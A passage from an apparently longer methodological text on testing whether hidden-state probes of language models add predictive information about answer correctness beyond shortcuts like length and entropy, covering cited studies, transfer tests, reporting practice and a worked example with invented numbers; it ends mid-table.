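The search for the failing step came closer to a true tie. The researchers counted a prediction as a hit if it was within two steps of the labelled step. On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, the probe trained for this task had an average hit rate of 46.3%, compared with 46.9% for the rule based on trace length. The interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 1.4 percentage points, which rules out a five-point lead for the probe. The probe's hit rate was lower than the rule's in all ten runs.

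But the two methods often succeeded on different traces. In every run, only one of them was right on about a third of the traces, and these were split roughly equally between the two. A system that always picked the right method for each trace would have a hit rate of about 64%. This is an upper limit, because no real system would always pick correctly and some of the hits are lucky guesses. The methods were only compared against each other, so how much a combined predictor would gain is unknown.

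The researchers also averaged the predictions of five probes trained from different random starting points. With one way of weighting the training examples, the average beat the length rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the other, the lead was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. This is weak evidence that the hidden states contain information about the failing step beyond what length provides, because the interval excluded zero under only one of the two weightings.

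A probe could pass even if its true lead was below the 0.05 margin, because the rule required only that its estimated lead reach 0.05 and its interval exclude zero. In a related task, one method passed with a lead of 0.055 on the larger model and failed with 0.049 on the smaller one, although every interval for both models included 0.05. These similar results would both have failed if the rule had required the lower end of the interval to exceed the margin.

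### A tie with entropy

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with a strong shortcut but had too few test cases to tell whether either performed better. Their label was whether irrelevant details disturb a model's confidence, not whether its answer is correct. For example, one problem is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and its text also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Four versions of the problem differ only in the floor area, and software checks that the correct answer cannot depend on it. A family of four versions counts as sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer is at least 0.5 lower in any of the other versions than in the standard one, a drop in probability of about 40% or more.

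Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of the 135 families in the comparison. The main probe used the average of the four hidden states at the prompt's last token. The entropy baseline was a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.760 |
| Entropy | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine features without hidden states | 0.705 |
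| Nine features plus hidden states | 0.772 |

The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than entropy's, with a 95% interval of −0.074 to 0.141. Its lead over the words of the prompt was 0.11, so a study without the entropy baseline would have reported a much larger lead. Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing probes with fitted uncertainty baselines for this reason. They acknowledge that 135 families are too few to resolve a difference of 0.03 to 0.05. The probe's layer was the best of 28 on these same families, which slightly inflates its AUROC.

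Adding hidden states to the nine features gave a gain of 0.067, with a 95% interval of −0.001 to 0.137. With a margin of 0.05, the result is unresolved, because the interval includes both zero and gains above 0.05. A 90% interval would run from about 0.009 to 0.125 and exclude zero, but switching to it after seeing the 95% interval would mean choosing the interval for its result. If the true gain were zero, the test would need about 410 families, three times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 0.05.

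The gain is also measured against a weak baseline. The baseline's nine features included the entropy measure, yet together they predicted less accurately than entropy alone. Cross-validation selected penalty strengths that varied by a factor of 10,000 between folds, which suggests there were too few families to fit the nine features reliably. The model with hidden states scored only 0.045 higher than entropy alone, and this difference was reported without an interval. The study therefore does not establish that the probe adds information beyond entropy, the best shortcut.

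The formula for two scores shows how much the probe could still add to entropy. If the two correlated at 0.5 within each class, their best combination would have an AUROC of about 0.777, a gain of 0.050 over entropy. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be 0.761, a gain of 0.034. Both calculations assume the measured AUROCs are exact, but the data are also consistent with a probe that predicts worse than entropy.

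### Little lead for correctness, more for refusal

Kazei applied the same kind of probe to two labels and found a larger lead for one of them. When Qwen3-1.7B does not know an answer, it either refuses or makes one up. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would answer correctly and, when it would not, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The table compares their accuracy with that of the strongest of four baselines built from the question:

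| Label | Questions | Baseline | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 784 | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 153 | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent events only | 393 | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 points |

The correctness results are close to a tie, but the hidden states may still add information. On the obscure questions, the 2.5-point difference is about four answers. The study also compares the probe with the baseline instead of combining them, so even an exact tie would leave unknown how much the probe adds to the baseline.

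For refusal, the lead is about four times the standard deviation between folds. Kazei argues that this contrast makes sense because the model determines whether it refuses, so the hidden state just before the answer must reflect that, whereas correctness depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

The contrast depends partly on the grader. Kazei repeated the comparison with labels from a stricter grader that could search the web, against only one baseline, built from the question's words. The probe's lead fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusal and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness.

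The refusal result also lacks an important baseline, since none of the four used the model's output probabilities. The probe worked best at the final layer, from which the model calculates its first word. Nearly all of the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei converted the probe's weights into scores for each token, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as".

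The first word might therefore predict refusal as well as the probe does. For another experiment, Kazei drew 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers about recent events. All 30 refusals began with a typical refusal opening, compared with 3 of the wrong answers. A rule based on the first word would classify 95% of these 60 responses correctly, while the probe was 87% accurate on recent events. The sample is small, and Kazei chose the list of openings after seeing the refusals and the probe's preferred tokens. Still, the probe beat question features, but that does not show it would add anything to the first token's probabilities, which are available at the same moment.

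The near-tie on correctness also did not hold for every model. Kazei tested Llama 3.2 3B on two larger collections of trivia questions, using samples in which half the answers were correct. The probe beat the strongest question baseline by an average of 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama refused much more often, but with refusals removed, its probe still led by 20.8 and 17.7 points. Model size probably does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and its probe led by only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This may have made correctness easier to read from its hidden states, but Kazei did not test this directly.

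### Why a probe might tie

The simplest explanation is that the probe reads the shortcut. If so, its score should correlate almost perfectly with the shortcut within each class, and it should do no better than chance among answers with the same shortcut value. Subhnil and colleagues found evidence against this for length. When they removed the linear effects of trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number, the correctness probe's AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger one. In both models, the probe kept most of its advantage over chance.

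Alternatively, the probe and the shortcuts may both reflect how hard the question is, without the probe reading length or confidence. In Mishra and colleagues' data, a probe trained to predict correct answers also predicted sensitivity to irrelevant details, with an AUROC of 0.766. The probe trained on sensitivity itself scored slightly lower, so the two labels have much in common, probably including difficulty. But when the researchers subtracted the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, the AUROC fell only to 0.738. Overlap with correctness therefore does not explain most of the signal, although a correctness probe is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

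A probe that beats the baseline may still be detecting only question difficulty, because output length and log-probability measure difficulty imperfectly. Kirin used a more informative test, comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A probe that detects only difficulty should do no better than chance on these pairs.

The probe may also be too weak to extract information that is present. Subhnil and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a task that asked whether a failed problem had been out of the model's reach from the start or had become unsolvable partway through. They compared hidden states with the output of transcoders, which are networks trained to re-express part of a layer's computation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The same type of classifier used each as input:

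| Input | AUROC, smaller model | AUROC, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline without hidden states | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Hidden states | 0.580 | 0.646 |
| Transcoder output | 0.667 | 0.721 |

If the researchers had tested only the hidden-state classifier, they would have found that the baseline predicted better. But transcoders calculate their output from the hidden states, so the hidden states must have contained the information. The classifier received sums over all the tokens in a trace, and summing the hidden states may have destroyed information that the transcoders had separated out before the summing. The transcoder input was also 40 to 64 times as wide, and the researchers did not test a random expansion of the same width, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain.

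Errors in the data can also make a probe look weak. In the search for the failing step, a processing mistake replaced the final step's hidden state with one from an earlier step in about half of the traces. The labels were also noisy, because the researchers located each failing step by sampling only 4 to 16 continuations from selected points in the trace. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels were the bigger problem. With such labels, even a perfect probe would have a hit rate below 100%, and how far below is unknown.

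To check for a weak probe, a researcher can train it on a quarter, half and all of the training questions. If validation AUROC is still rising when the probe is trained on all of them, a tie may reflect a shortage of training data. This could well apply to the study by Mishra and colleagues, who fitted 3,584 weights to only 134 families at a time. It is also worth trying other layers, token positions and types of probe on the training data.

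Another useful check is to run the same procedure on a label that the hidden states are known to contain. Kazei's results for refusal partly provide this check. The procedure found little for correctness in Qwen3-1.7B, but it found a clear signal for refusal in the same model and a large one for correctness in Llama, so a general fault in the method is unlikely. However, a linear probe can work for refusal and still miss a more complicated signal for correctness.

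### When a tied probe is still useful

A probe that adds nothing to the baseline may still be able to replace it. Its clearest advantage is that a probe on the prompt can predict an error before the model starts writing, while length and mean log-probability are available only once the answer is finished. A system could then send the question to a larger model without first generating an answer that is likely to be wrong.

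A probe does not always give an earlier signal than the baseline. Mishra and colleagues emphasise that their probe gives a warning before the model answers, but their entropy baseline comes from the same run over the prompt, so it is available just as early.

Whether a probe saves computation also depends on the baseline. Once the hidden states are available, a linear probe needs only one weighted sum, which takes much less computation than sampling several answers or asking another model to judge them. It saves no computation over log-probability or entropy, which the model produces anyway, and it requires hidden states, which many commercial services do not provide. Mishra and colleagues' main probe also needs all four versions of a problem. A separately tuned probe that needs only one version had an AUROC of 0.747, slightly below the main probe's 0.760.

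Two predictors with similar AUROCs can also differ in how trustworthy their probabilities are. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping predictions of similar size and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the actual rate in each group. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the results were mixed:

| Measure (lower is better) | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.214 | 0.204 |
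| Expected calibration error | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| Sensitive families missed when 10% of the others are flagged | 64.3% | 71.4% |

The probe had a better Brier score, but entropy had a lower calibration error and missed 45 sensitive families, compared with the probe's 50. None of these differences has an uncertainty interval, and with 135 families they could easily be due to chance. Better calibration is rarely a strong reason to prefer a probe, because a researcher can usually recalibrate the baseline by fitting a simple curve to its predictions on validation data.

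Replacing the baseline with the probe also requires evidence that the probe is not much worse, which a tie does not provide. In Mishra and colleagues' data, the 90% interval for the probe's lead over entropy runs from about −0.057 to 0.123. If the largest acceptable shortfall is 0.05, the probe could still be worse than entropy by more than that.

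## Repeating the test on new data

A gain on one dataset may not appear on another. Length may predict correctness less well on the new questions, or the hidden states may represent correctness differently, and either change can create or remove a gain. The researcher therefore runs the test twice on the new data, first with frozen models, which are left exactly as fitted on the original data, and then with models refitted on a sample of the new data.

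### Length on other benchmarks

Althoubi compared MATH-500 with four other benchmarks. AIME and AMC contain open-ended competition problems, while GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice. On MATH-500, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. On the other four benchmarks combined, the AUROC was lower in every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. Predicting correctness from raw length requires no training, so overfitting cannot explain the drop.

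The study's probe declined less in performance than length did in all eight models, and in two it improved. Log-probability improved in six. A probe could therefore improve relative to a length baseline but worsen relative to a log-probability baseline on the same new data.

Much of the drop probably comes from answer format, because length predicts correctness less well on multiple-choice questions. Combining benchmarks may also have contributed. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 16,058 tokens per AIME problem and 4,896 per MMLU-Pro problem, so a correct AIME answer could easily be longer than an incorrect MMLU-Pro one.

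On MATH-500, Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest AUROC, and the other Gemma model had the third highest. These two models are Althoubi's most direct evidence against Devic and colleagues' claim that length becomes informative through reasoning training. Qwen3 with reasoning switched off is less direct evidence because it still has the weights of a reasoning-trained model. Althoubi had predicted a stronger link in the reasoning models and reports that the prediction failed.

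### When the probe's direction does not transfer

A probe's weights define a direction in the hidden states, and the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers can differ between datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. The probes' AUROCs on HaluEval were between 0.18 and 0.47, below chance. Probes refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the old and new directions were almost perpendicular. The original probes therefore missed a strong signal in the hidden states, but that signal may not have been correctness, because a refitted probe can also learn the new dataset's shortcuts.

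One cause is training data in which two properties always occur together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work on probes trained only where a model answers truthfully. Such a probe may have learned either which answer is correct or which answer the model will give, and the training data cannot distinguish the two.

How well a probe transfers to new data can also depend on its layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near zero, which means they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. Probes from the middle layers transferred well. This difference would not have shown up in validation data from the original source.

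Probes transfer better for some models than for others. Kazei tested correctness probes across three datasets without refitting them. Llama's probes beat the accuracy of always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on their own dataset and by 15.2 on the others. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than this baseline, on average, on the other datasets.

A more general direction may still exist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that one probe's AUROC fell to about 0.28 on other kinds of truthfulness data, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each.

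### The frozen and refitted tests

The procedure needs labelled answers to new questions:

1. Set aside a small sample of the new questions, say 200, for refitting. The rest are the test set.
2. Freeze the probe, the composite baseline and the combined model, including the layer, the compression and the rescaling. Score the test set with all three and calculate the gain.
3. Refit all three on the 200 questions, using out-of-fold probe scores for the combined model as before.
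4. Score the same test set with the refitted models and calculate the gain again.
5. Put an interval on each gain by resampling the new test questions.

The frozen test shows whether adding the existing probe would improve predictions on a new kind of question without labels. The refitted test shows whether the hidden states in the new data add information that a probe can learn from 200 questions.

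| Frozen gain | Refitted gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Above zero | The probe adds information that transfers |
| Zero or below | Above zero | The hidden states add information, but the old probe or its weight does not suit the new data |
| Above zero | Near zero | The frozen baseline failed on the new data, or the sample was too small to retrain the probe |
| Zero or below | Near zero | There is no evidence of added information on the new data |

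As before, a gain near zero counts as evidence against a worthwhile contribution only if its interval lies below the margin.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example of why both sides need refitting. One dataset contains statements that one number is larger than another, and a second contains statements that one number is smaller. A text classifier that used only the wording was 99% accurate on the first dataset and 97% on the second when trained on each separately. When it was trained on "larger" and tested on "smaller", its accuracy was 0%, because the same pairs of numbers had the opposite labels.

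A published probe on Llama-2-70B scored 55% on the same transfer. It beat the frozen text classifier by 55 points but was only slightly better than guessing. Refitting only the classifier would put the classifier 42 points ahead of the probe, but that comparison would be equally unfair.

A frozen test can also provide strong evidence for a probe. When trained on both number datasets and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, the text classifier was 49% accurate and the probes were 97% accurate. The probes' accuracy therefore could not have come from wording learned from the number statements.

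The refitted test favours the baseline when the sample is small, because 200 questions may be enough to fit ten shortcut weights but not 2,048 hidden-state weights. The researcher can repeat the test with 100, 200 and 400 questions to see whether the gain is still rising with sample size. The researcher can also keep the probe's weights and refit only the baseline and the combined model, so the combined model has only one more weight to fit than the baseline. This tests whether the old direction still carries information, even if its relationship with correctness has weakened or reversed.

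### Why a frozen combined model can score below the baseline

The combined model's weights reflect how useful the probe was on the original data. Suppose the probe and the baseline both had an AUROC of 0.75 there, with normally distributed scores that were uncorrelated within each class. The best combination weighted them equally. The table shows what happens if the baseline stays at 0.75 on new data but the probe changes:

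| Probe AUROC | Frozen combined model | Refitted combined model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (original data) | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| 0.55 | 0.714 | 0.754 |
| 0.35 | 0.581 | 0.781 |

In the second row, the probe still predicts in the right direction, but the frozen model gives it too much weight and scores 0.036 below the baseline. In the third row, the probe's direction has reversed. The frozen model loses 0.169, while a model refitted on enough data gives the probe a negative weight and gains 0.031.

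Althoubi fitted a linear model on MATH-500 that combined six signals, including a probe, length, log-probability and the agreement among eight sampled answers. Its advantage over agreement alone did not transfer to other benchmarks. Across all five benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was 0.0118 higher on average than that of agreement alone. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, it was 0.0003 lower on average, and it was lower for five of the eight models, by up to 0.039. The comparison adds five signals at once, so it does not isolate the probe's contribution.

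Log loss is more fragile than AUROC in a frozen test because it also depends on calibration. When Althoubi fitted the combination on Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3, the AUROC was 0.837, close to the 0.870 of a combination fitted on Olmo 3. But the expected calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the combination fitted on Olmo 3. A high log loss in a frozen test may therefore mean that the probabilities are poorly calibrated, even though the ranking is still good.

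### When the new data leave less to predict

A smaller gain on new data does not always mean the hidden states have become less informative. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a task whose best possible prediction is known. The target was a measure of the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the gain in R² from adding hidden states to a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the largest gain available from the full input, estimated with the same kind of linear predictor, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states supplied about 95% of the available gain in both cases.

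For real answers, the largest possible gain is usually unknown, but multiple-choice questions allow a rough upper limit on AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c) / (1 − c). No signal from the model can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, which gives

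highest possible AUROC = K/a + 0.5 × (1 − K)c/a

Gemma 3 12B was 38.6% accurate on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, so K is 0.18 and the limit is 0.735. A probe could not add 0.10 to a baseline that scored 0.70 there, although it might do so on open-ended questions. The limit is only a guide because it assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random.

### Code correctness across languages and benchmarks

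*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift* compared six frozen predictors on programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They came from four families:

- Output confidence was the probability of the model's "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a program was correct.
- Eigenscore used the hidden states of several programs for the same problem.
- Two methods, a linear probe and a direction found from pairs of passing and failing programs, used the hidden states directly.
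- Two causal methods used a six-dimensional part of the hidden state. The researchers found it by copying values between inputs and checking whether the model's verdict changed to match.

The study predicted both whether a program passed its tests and whether the model's verdict on it was right. The researchers trained on Python, C++ or Java and tested on another language, using different problems. The table shows average AUROCs for confidence and the linear probe:

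| Label and model | Confidence, same → new language | Probe, same → new language | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen3-Coder | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.119 → 0.035 |
| Program, gpt-oss | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.163 → 0.002 |
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.117 → 0.025 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.232 → 0.132 |

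Hidden states kept only part of their lead. On program correctness, the probe's remaining lead for Qwen3-Coder was not significant, but the other three hidden-state methods still had significant leads of 0.044 to 0.054 over confidence. No trained method had a significant lead for gpt-oss. On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, a probe on the six-dimensional part did better than the ordinary probe and kept a lead of 0.085 over confidence.

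The linear probe's lead mostly disappeared when the benchmark changed. The researchers transferred predictors between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. Across two models, two labels and two directions of transfer, the probe scored below confidence in seven of eight comparisons and led by 0.006 in the other.

Much of the signal that transferred to a new language reflected problem difficulty. Among programs for the same problem, every method predicted correctness there with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64. For Qwen3-Coder in the original language, a probe that used only the problem had an AUROC of 0.891, about the same as one that also used the program (0.886).

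These tests compare frozen predictors with each other, so they do not show whether a probe would add information beyond confidence after refitting. Confidence also has an advantage in a frozen test because it has no trained weights that could fail to transfer. The researchers suggest testing whether a few labels from the new setting are enough to adapt the predictors.

### Word frequencies and probes on reasoning traces

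Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks about models' reasoning, most of them using Qwen3-32B, and compared TF-IDF classifiers with linear and other probes. Their main score is the share of positive cases classified correctly multiplied by the share of negative cases classified correctly, so random guessing gives 0.25. They chose each threshold on validation data and then kept it fixed.

No method was best on every task. In one task, the classifier had to predict whether a user's stated opinion had changed the model's answer. The linear probe scored 0.809 on moral dilemmas, but on a new task about sarcasm, the probes fell to about chance and TF-IDF declined least. In another task, the prompt attributed an answer to a Stanford professor. On new questions, TF-IDF fell from 0.65 to 0.40, while a probe that combined all the tokens rose from 0.60 to 0.67. But the new data contained only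 20 questions, so that rise could easily be due to chance.

Part of the decline on the sarcasm task came from the threshold. If the classifier's outputs on new data all lie above the frozen threshold, it flags every case and scores zero, even if it ranks the cases perfectly. Ivanova and colleagues found that AUROC fell less and concluded that the thresholds had not transferred. A researcher can distinguish a badly placed threshold from poor ranking by also reporting AUROC, or by resetting both models' thresholds on the same small sample.

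To predict whether Qwen was about to stop reasoning, the researchers trained one set of classifiers on mathematics puzzles and another on varied non-mathematical questions. They tested both sets on the same puzzles, so any difference in their performance came from training and tuning, not from the difficulty of the test. They also balanced positive and negative cases within each 500-token band, which removed most of the information in length. All the probes trained on the non-mathematical questions had AUROCs above 0.90.

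Controlling for length did not remove every shortcut from the tasks. In the task about users' opinions, a baseline using only the entropy of the model's answer during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a classifier could succeed there by detecting uncertainty instead of deference to the user. A probe for that task would need to add information beyond entropy, on both the original and new data, before its success could be evidence that it detects more than uncertainty.

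## Reporting the result

A gain of 0.02 in AUROC means little unless the reader knows what the baseline contained, how many errors were in the test set, and whether the researcher chose the layer or the margin after seeing the results. A good write-up includes these facts and enough data for someone else to try a different baseline.

### What to fix beforehand

The researcher should write down at least seven decisions before looking at any test results. The entries on the right come from an invented study that the later examples also use.

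| Decision | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Label | The final number matches the reference answer |
| Moment of reading | Last token of the finished answer |
| Baseline features | Output length, mean log-probability, mean entropy, prompt length |
| Main measure | AUROC |
| Margin | A gain of 0.03 |
| Unit of resampling | The question, with all four of its answers |
| Rule for choosing the layer | Highest probe AUROC on the validation questions |

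The plan should also include a conclusion for every possible outcome. Kirin's plan allowed only two headlines, "beyond difficulty" and "mostly difficulty". The gain of 0.053 on the second set of logic puzzles counted as unresolved under that plan, but the headline rule still gave "mostly difficulty", which the data do not establish.

Small technical choices can affect the result. Kirin fixed the analysis code in advance, but the result for the logic puzzles depended on how the data were divided into folds, and that still varied with how the computer ordered tied values. Subhnil and colleagues found that reordering the rows of identical input changed a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01, which is more than the difference between the lead that met their margin (0.055) and the one that did not (0.049). Saving the fold assignments, row order and random seeds lets others reproduce the exact result.

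If the label depends on a cutoff, the researcher can fix one value and report results at other values as a check. Mishra and colleagues used a pilot of 30 problem families to set their cutoff, a log-probability drop of 0.5, before training any probe. They then varied the cutoff from 0.1 to 2.0, and the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.722 and 0.782. Analyses the researcher thinks of later are also worth reporting, as long as the text says they were added later, as Kirin's does.

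### What to report

The results should include:

- the numbers of questions, answers and cases in the rarer class, with the reason for every exclusion
- the AUROC of each shortcut, the composite baseline, the probe and the combined model
- the head-to-head difference and the gain, each with a paired interval and a note on whether the models were fixed or refitted
- log loss, and preferably a calibration plot
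- the results for every layer and seed tried
- a file with the scores for each answer

Excluding data can change the class balance. Mishra and colleagues built 155 families and set 15 aside for a later test. They then removed five more because software could not parse the model's answers. In all five, the model's confidence had been stable. Readers can judge the effect of this small exclusion only because the paper reports which class the removed families belonged to.

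All the predictors also need to be scored on the same answers. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) compares a probe with log-probability, entropy and agreement among samples when a model calls outside software. Some records contain no such call, so there are no call tokens from which to calculate a log-probability. The study keeps these records in its full dataset but leaves them out of the comparison. It also states that a negative difference favours the baseline, so readers don't have to guess which score was subtracted from which.

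An overall AUROC can hide differences between groups of questions. Mishra and colleagues tested a frozen probe on the 15 families they had set aside, and its AUROC was 0.820 overall but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two types of problem in that set. The overall figure was higher because the probe tended to give one type higher scores than the other. They also report that 71% of held-out families shared a cluster of similar templates with training families, so their main result may not carry over to new kinds of problems.

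Recalibration can change which predictor looks best on log loss and calibration. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a small neural-network probe had the lowest expected calibration error of six confidence signals, while a linear probe had the best Brier score. After Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, the signals based on the model's output were much more competitive on calibration error. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, but only narrowly (0.184 against 0.187). Reporting both measures before and after recalibration prevents a researcher from choosing the most flattering of the four comparisons.

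Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of practical benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each class. They favour "proper" measures, on which no predictions can score better on average than the true probabilities. F1, which some probe studies use as their main result, was the only one of the 32 that was not proper and had no clear focus on either statistical performance or the consequences of mistakes.

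They also object to the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision approximates, because it depends on how common the event is and ignores correctly dismissed cases. They concede that those cases may not matter in some uses outside medicine. Flagging a few suspicious answers for review could be one such use.

The score file should have one row per answer, with the question's identifier, the fold, the label, every shortcut, the out-of-fold probe score and both models' predictions. Including the prompt and the answer lets others test a text classifier. Mishra and colleagues released their probe predictions and baseline scores for each family, so anyone can add the probe to entropy alone and compute an interval for the gain, which the paper does not do.

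The release should also include the settings used to generate the answers. Subhnil and colleagues published their data, but they had not kept the script that sampled the continuations used for their failure labels and could not recover its random seed. Others can reanalyse those labels but cannot regenerate them exactly.

### A worked report

All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher trained the models on other questions, then tested them on 300 questions with four answers each. Of the 1,200 answers, 360 were incorrect. The researcher computed the 95% intervals by resampling whole questions while keeping the trained models fixed. For both measures, a positive difference is an improvement.

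| | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | 0.668 | 0.573 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.694 | 0.560 |
| Mean entropy | 0.681 | 0.566 |
| Prompt length | 0.590 | 0.600 |
| Composite baseline | 0.742 | 0.530 |
| Probe | 0.748 | 0.525 |
| Combined model | 0.761 | 0.516 |
| Head-to-head difference | +0.006 [−0.028, 0.040] | +0.005 [−0.019, 0.029] |
| Gain | +0.019 [0.002, 0.036] | +0.014 [0.002, 0.026] |

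Two sentences belong under this table:

> Adding the probe to the composite baseline raised AUROC by 0.019 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.036). The probe therefore adds information to this baseline, but we cannot tell from these data whether the gain reaches the margin of 0.03.

The data support the claim that the probe adds something, because the whole interval for the gain, 0.002 to 0.036, is above zero. We could say the gain matters only if the whole interval were at or above the 0.03 margin, and call it negligible only if the whole interval were below it. The interval includes the margin, so the data support neither claim. Although the estimate of 0.019 is below the margin, a true gain of 0.035 is also consistent with these data. A 90% interval would also include the margin, since it would run from about 0.005 to 0.033.

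If the estimate stayed at 0.019, the upper end of the 95% interval would fall to the margin at about 720 questions. The study would need about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that a true gain of 0.019 is below the margin.

The head-to-head interval does not show whether the probe or the baseline predicts better. Its lower end is −0.028, so if the researcher had decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to 0.03, the data would narrowly support using the probe in place of the baseline.

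### Cook's recommendations

Medical researchers face the same problem when they add a new blood test to an established model of heart disease. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, recommends the following steps:

1. Test whether the marker improves the model, preferably with a likelihood-ratio test.
2. Assess the calibration and discrimination of both models. Discrimination is what AUROC measures.
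3. If particular risk levels guide decisions, show how many people the new model moves from one level to another and whether the moves are correct.
4. Consider whether decisions based on the new model would do more good than harm.
5. Check every measure on data that played no part in fitting or selecting the models, and preferably on data from elsewhere.

Cook warns that a statistically significant improvement may be too small to affect any decision. A large AUROC does not guarantee an effect on decisions either, and Van Calster and colleagues reject the idea of a minimum AUROC for a useful model. Both suggest net benefit, which weighs correct decisions against mistakes.

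Suppose that missing an error in the invented study costs three times as much as reviewing a correct answer. With calibrated probabilities, Cook's formula for the best threshold gives 1 / (1 + 3), so the system should flag answers with at least a 25% chance of being wrong. The net benefit per answer is

(errors flagged − correct answers flagged / 3) / 1,200

| | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Net benefit |
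|---|---|---|---|
| Composite baseline | 277 | 358 | 0.131 |
| Combined model | 279 | 337 | 0.139 |
| Flag every answer | 360 | 840 | 0.067 |

Over 1,200 answers, adding the probe gives the same net benefit as catching nine more errors with no additional unnecessary reviews. Most of the benefit comes from 21 fewer unnecessary reviews, which may be easier for a team to value than a gain of 0.019 in AUROC. The difference in net benefit needs its own interval. If the relative harm of missed errors and unnecessary reviews is uncertain, a decision curve can show the net benefit over a range of thresholds.

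Cook is more cautious about the net reclassification index. For predicted probabilities of error, it is

(share of errors moved up − share moved down) + (share of correct answers moved down − share moved up)

where "up" means into a higher risk category. One problem is that the result depends on where the categories begin. Suppose adding a probe raises the predicted probability from 0.28 to 0.32 for 30 of 100 errors and changes nothing else. With a single boundary at 0.30, the index is 0.30. With the boundary at 0.35, it is zero.

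A category-free version counts every movement, however small, so it would also give 0.30 here. Cook notes that it behaves more like a test of association than a measure of improvement, and can be erratic when the marker is not normally distributed. Restricting the index to people at intermediate risk introduces another bias, so that random movements can produce a large and significant result.

The most serious objection is that the index is not a proper measure, so a useless marker can have a positive index, as in the example from Fan and colleagues. Cook gives the same warning about the integrated discrimination improvement, which measures how much further apart the average predictions for the two classes become, but she accepts it as a supplementary measure for well-calibrated models.

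Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, describe a reply to this objection: fitting a model by maximum likelihood makes its average prediction match the overall event rate. But this is guaranteed only on the data used for fitting, not on held-out questions, and a model can match the overall rate while being badly wrong for both long and short answers.

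Researchers often rely on the index anyway. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* examined studies that added heart-scan measurements to a standard risk score. Complete reporting of reclassification was uncommon (31.4%), but most studies drew strong conclusions from the index (68.7%). Anyone who uses the index for a probe should report the reclassified shares separately for errors and correct answers, because a benefit in one class can hide harm in the other.

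### Wording the conclusion

The table gives four invented results, all with a margin of 0.03, and a sentence that each one supports.

| Gain in AUROC [95% interval] | Supported | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gain: 0.060 [0.041, 0.079] | "Adding the probe to the baseline improved AUROC by more than the margin." | "The model knows when it is wrong." |
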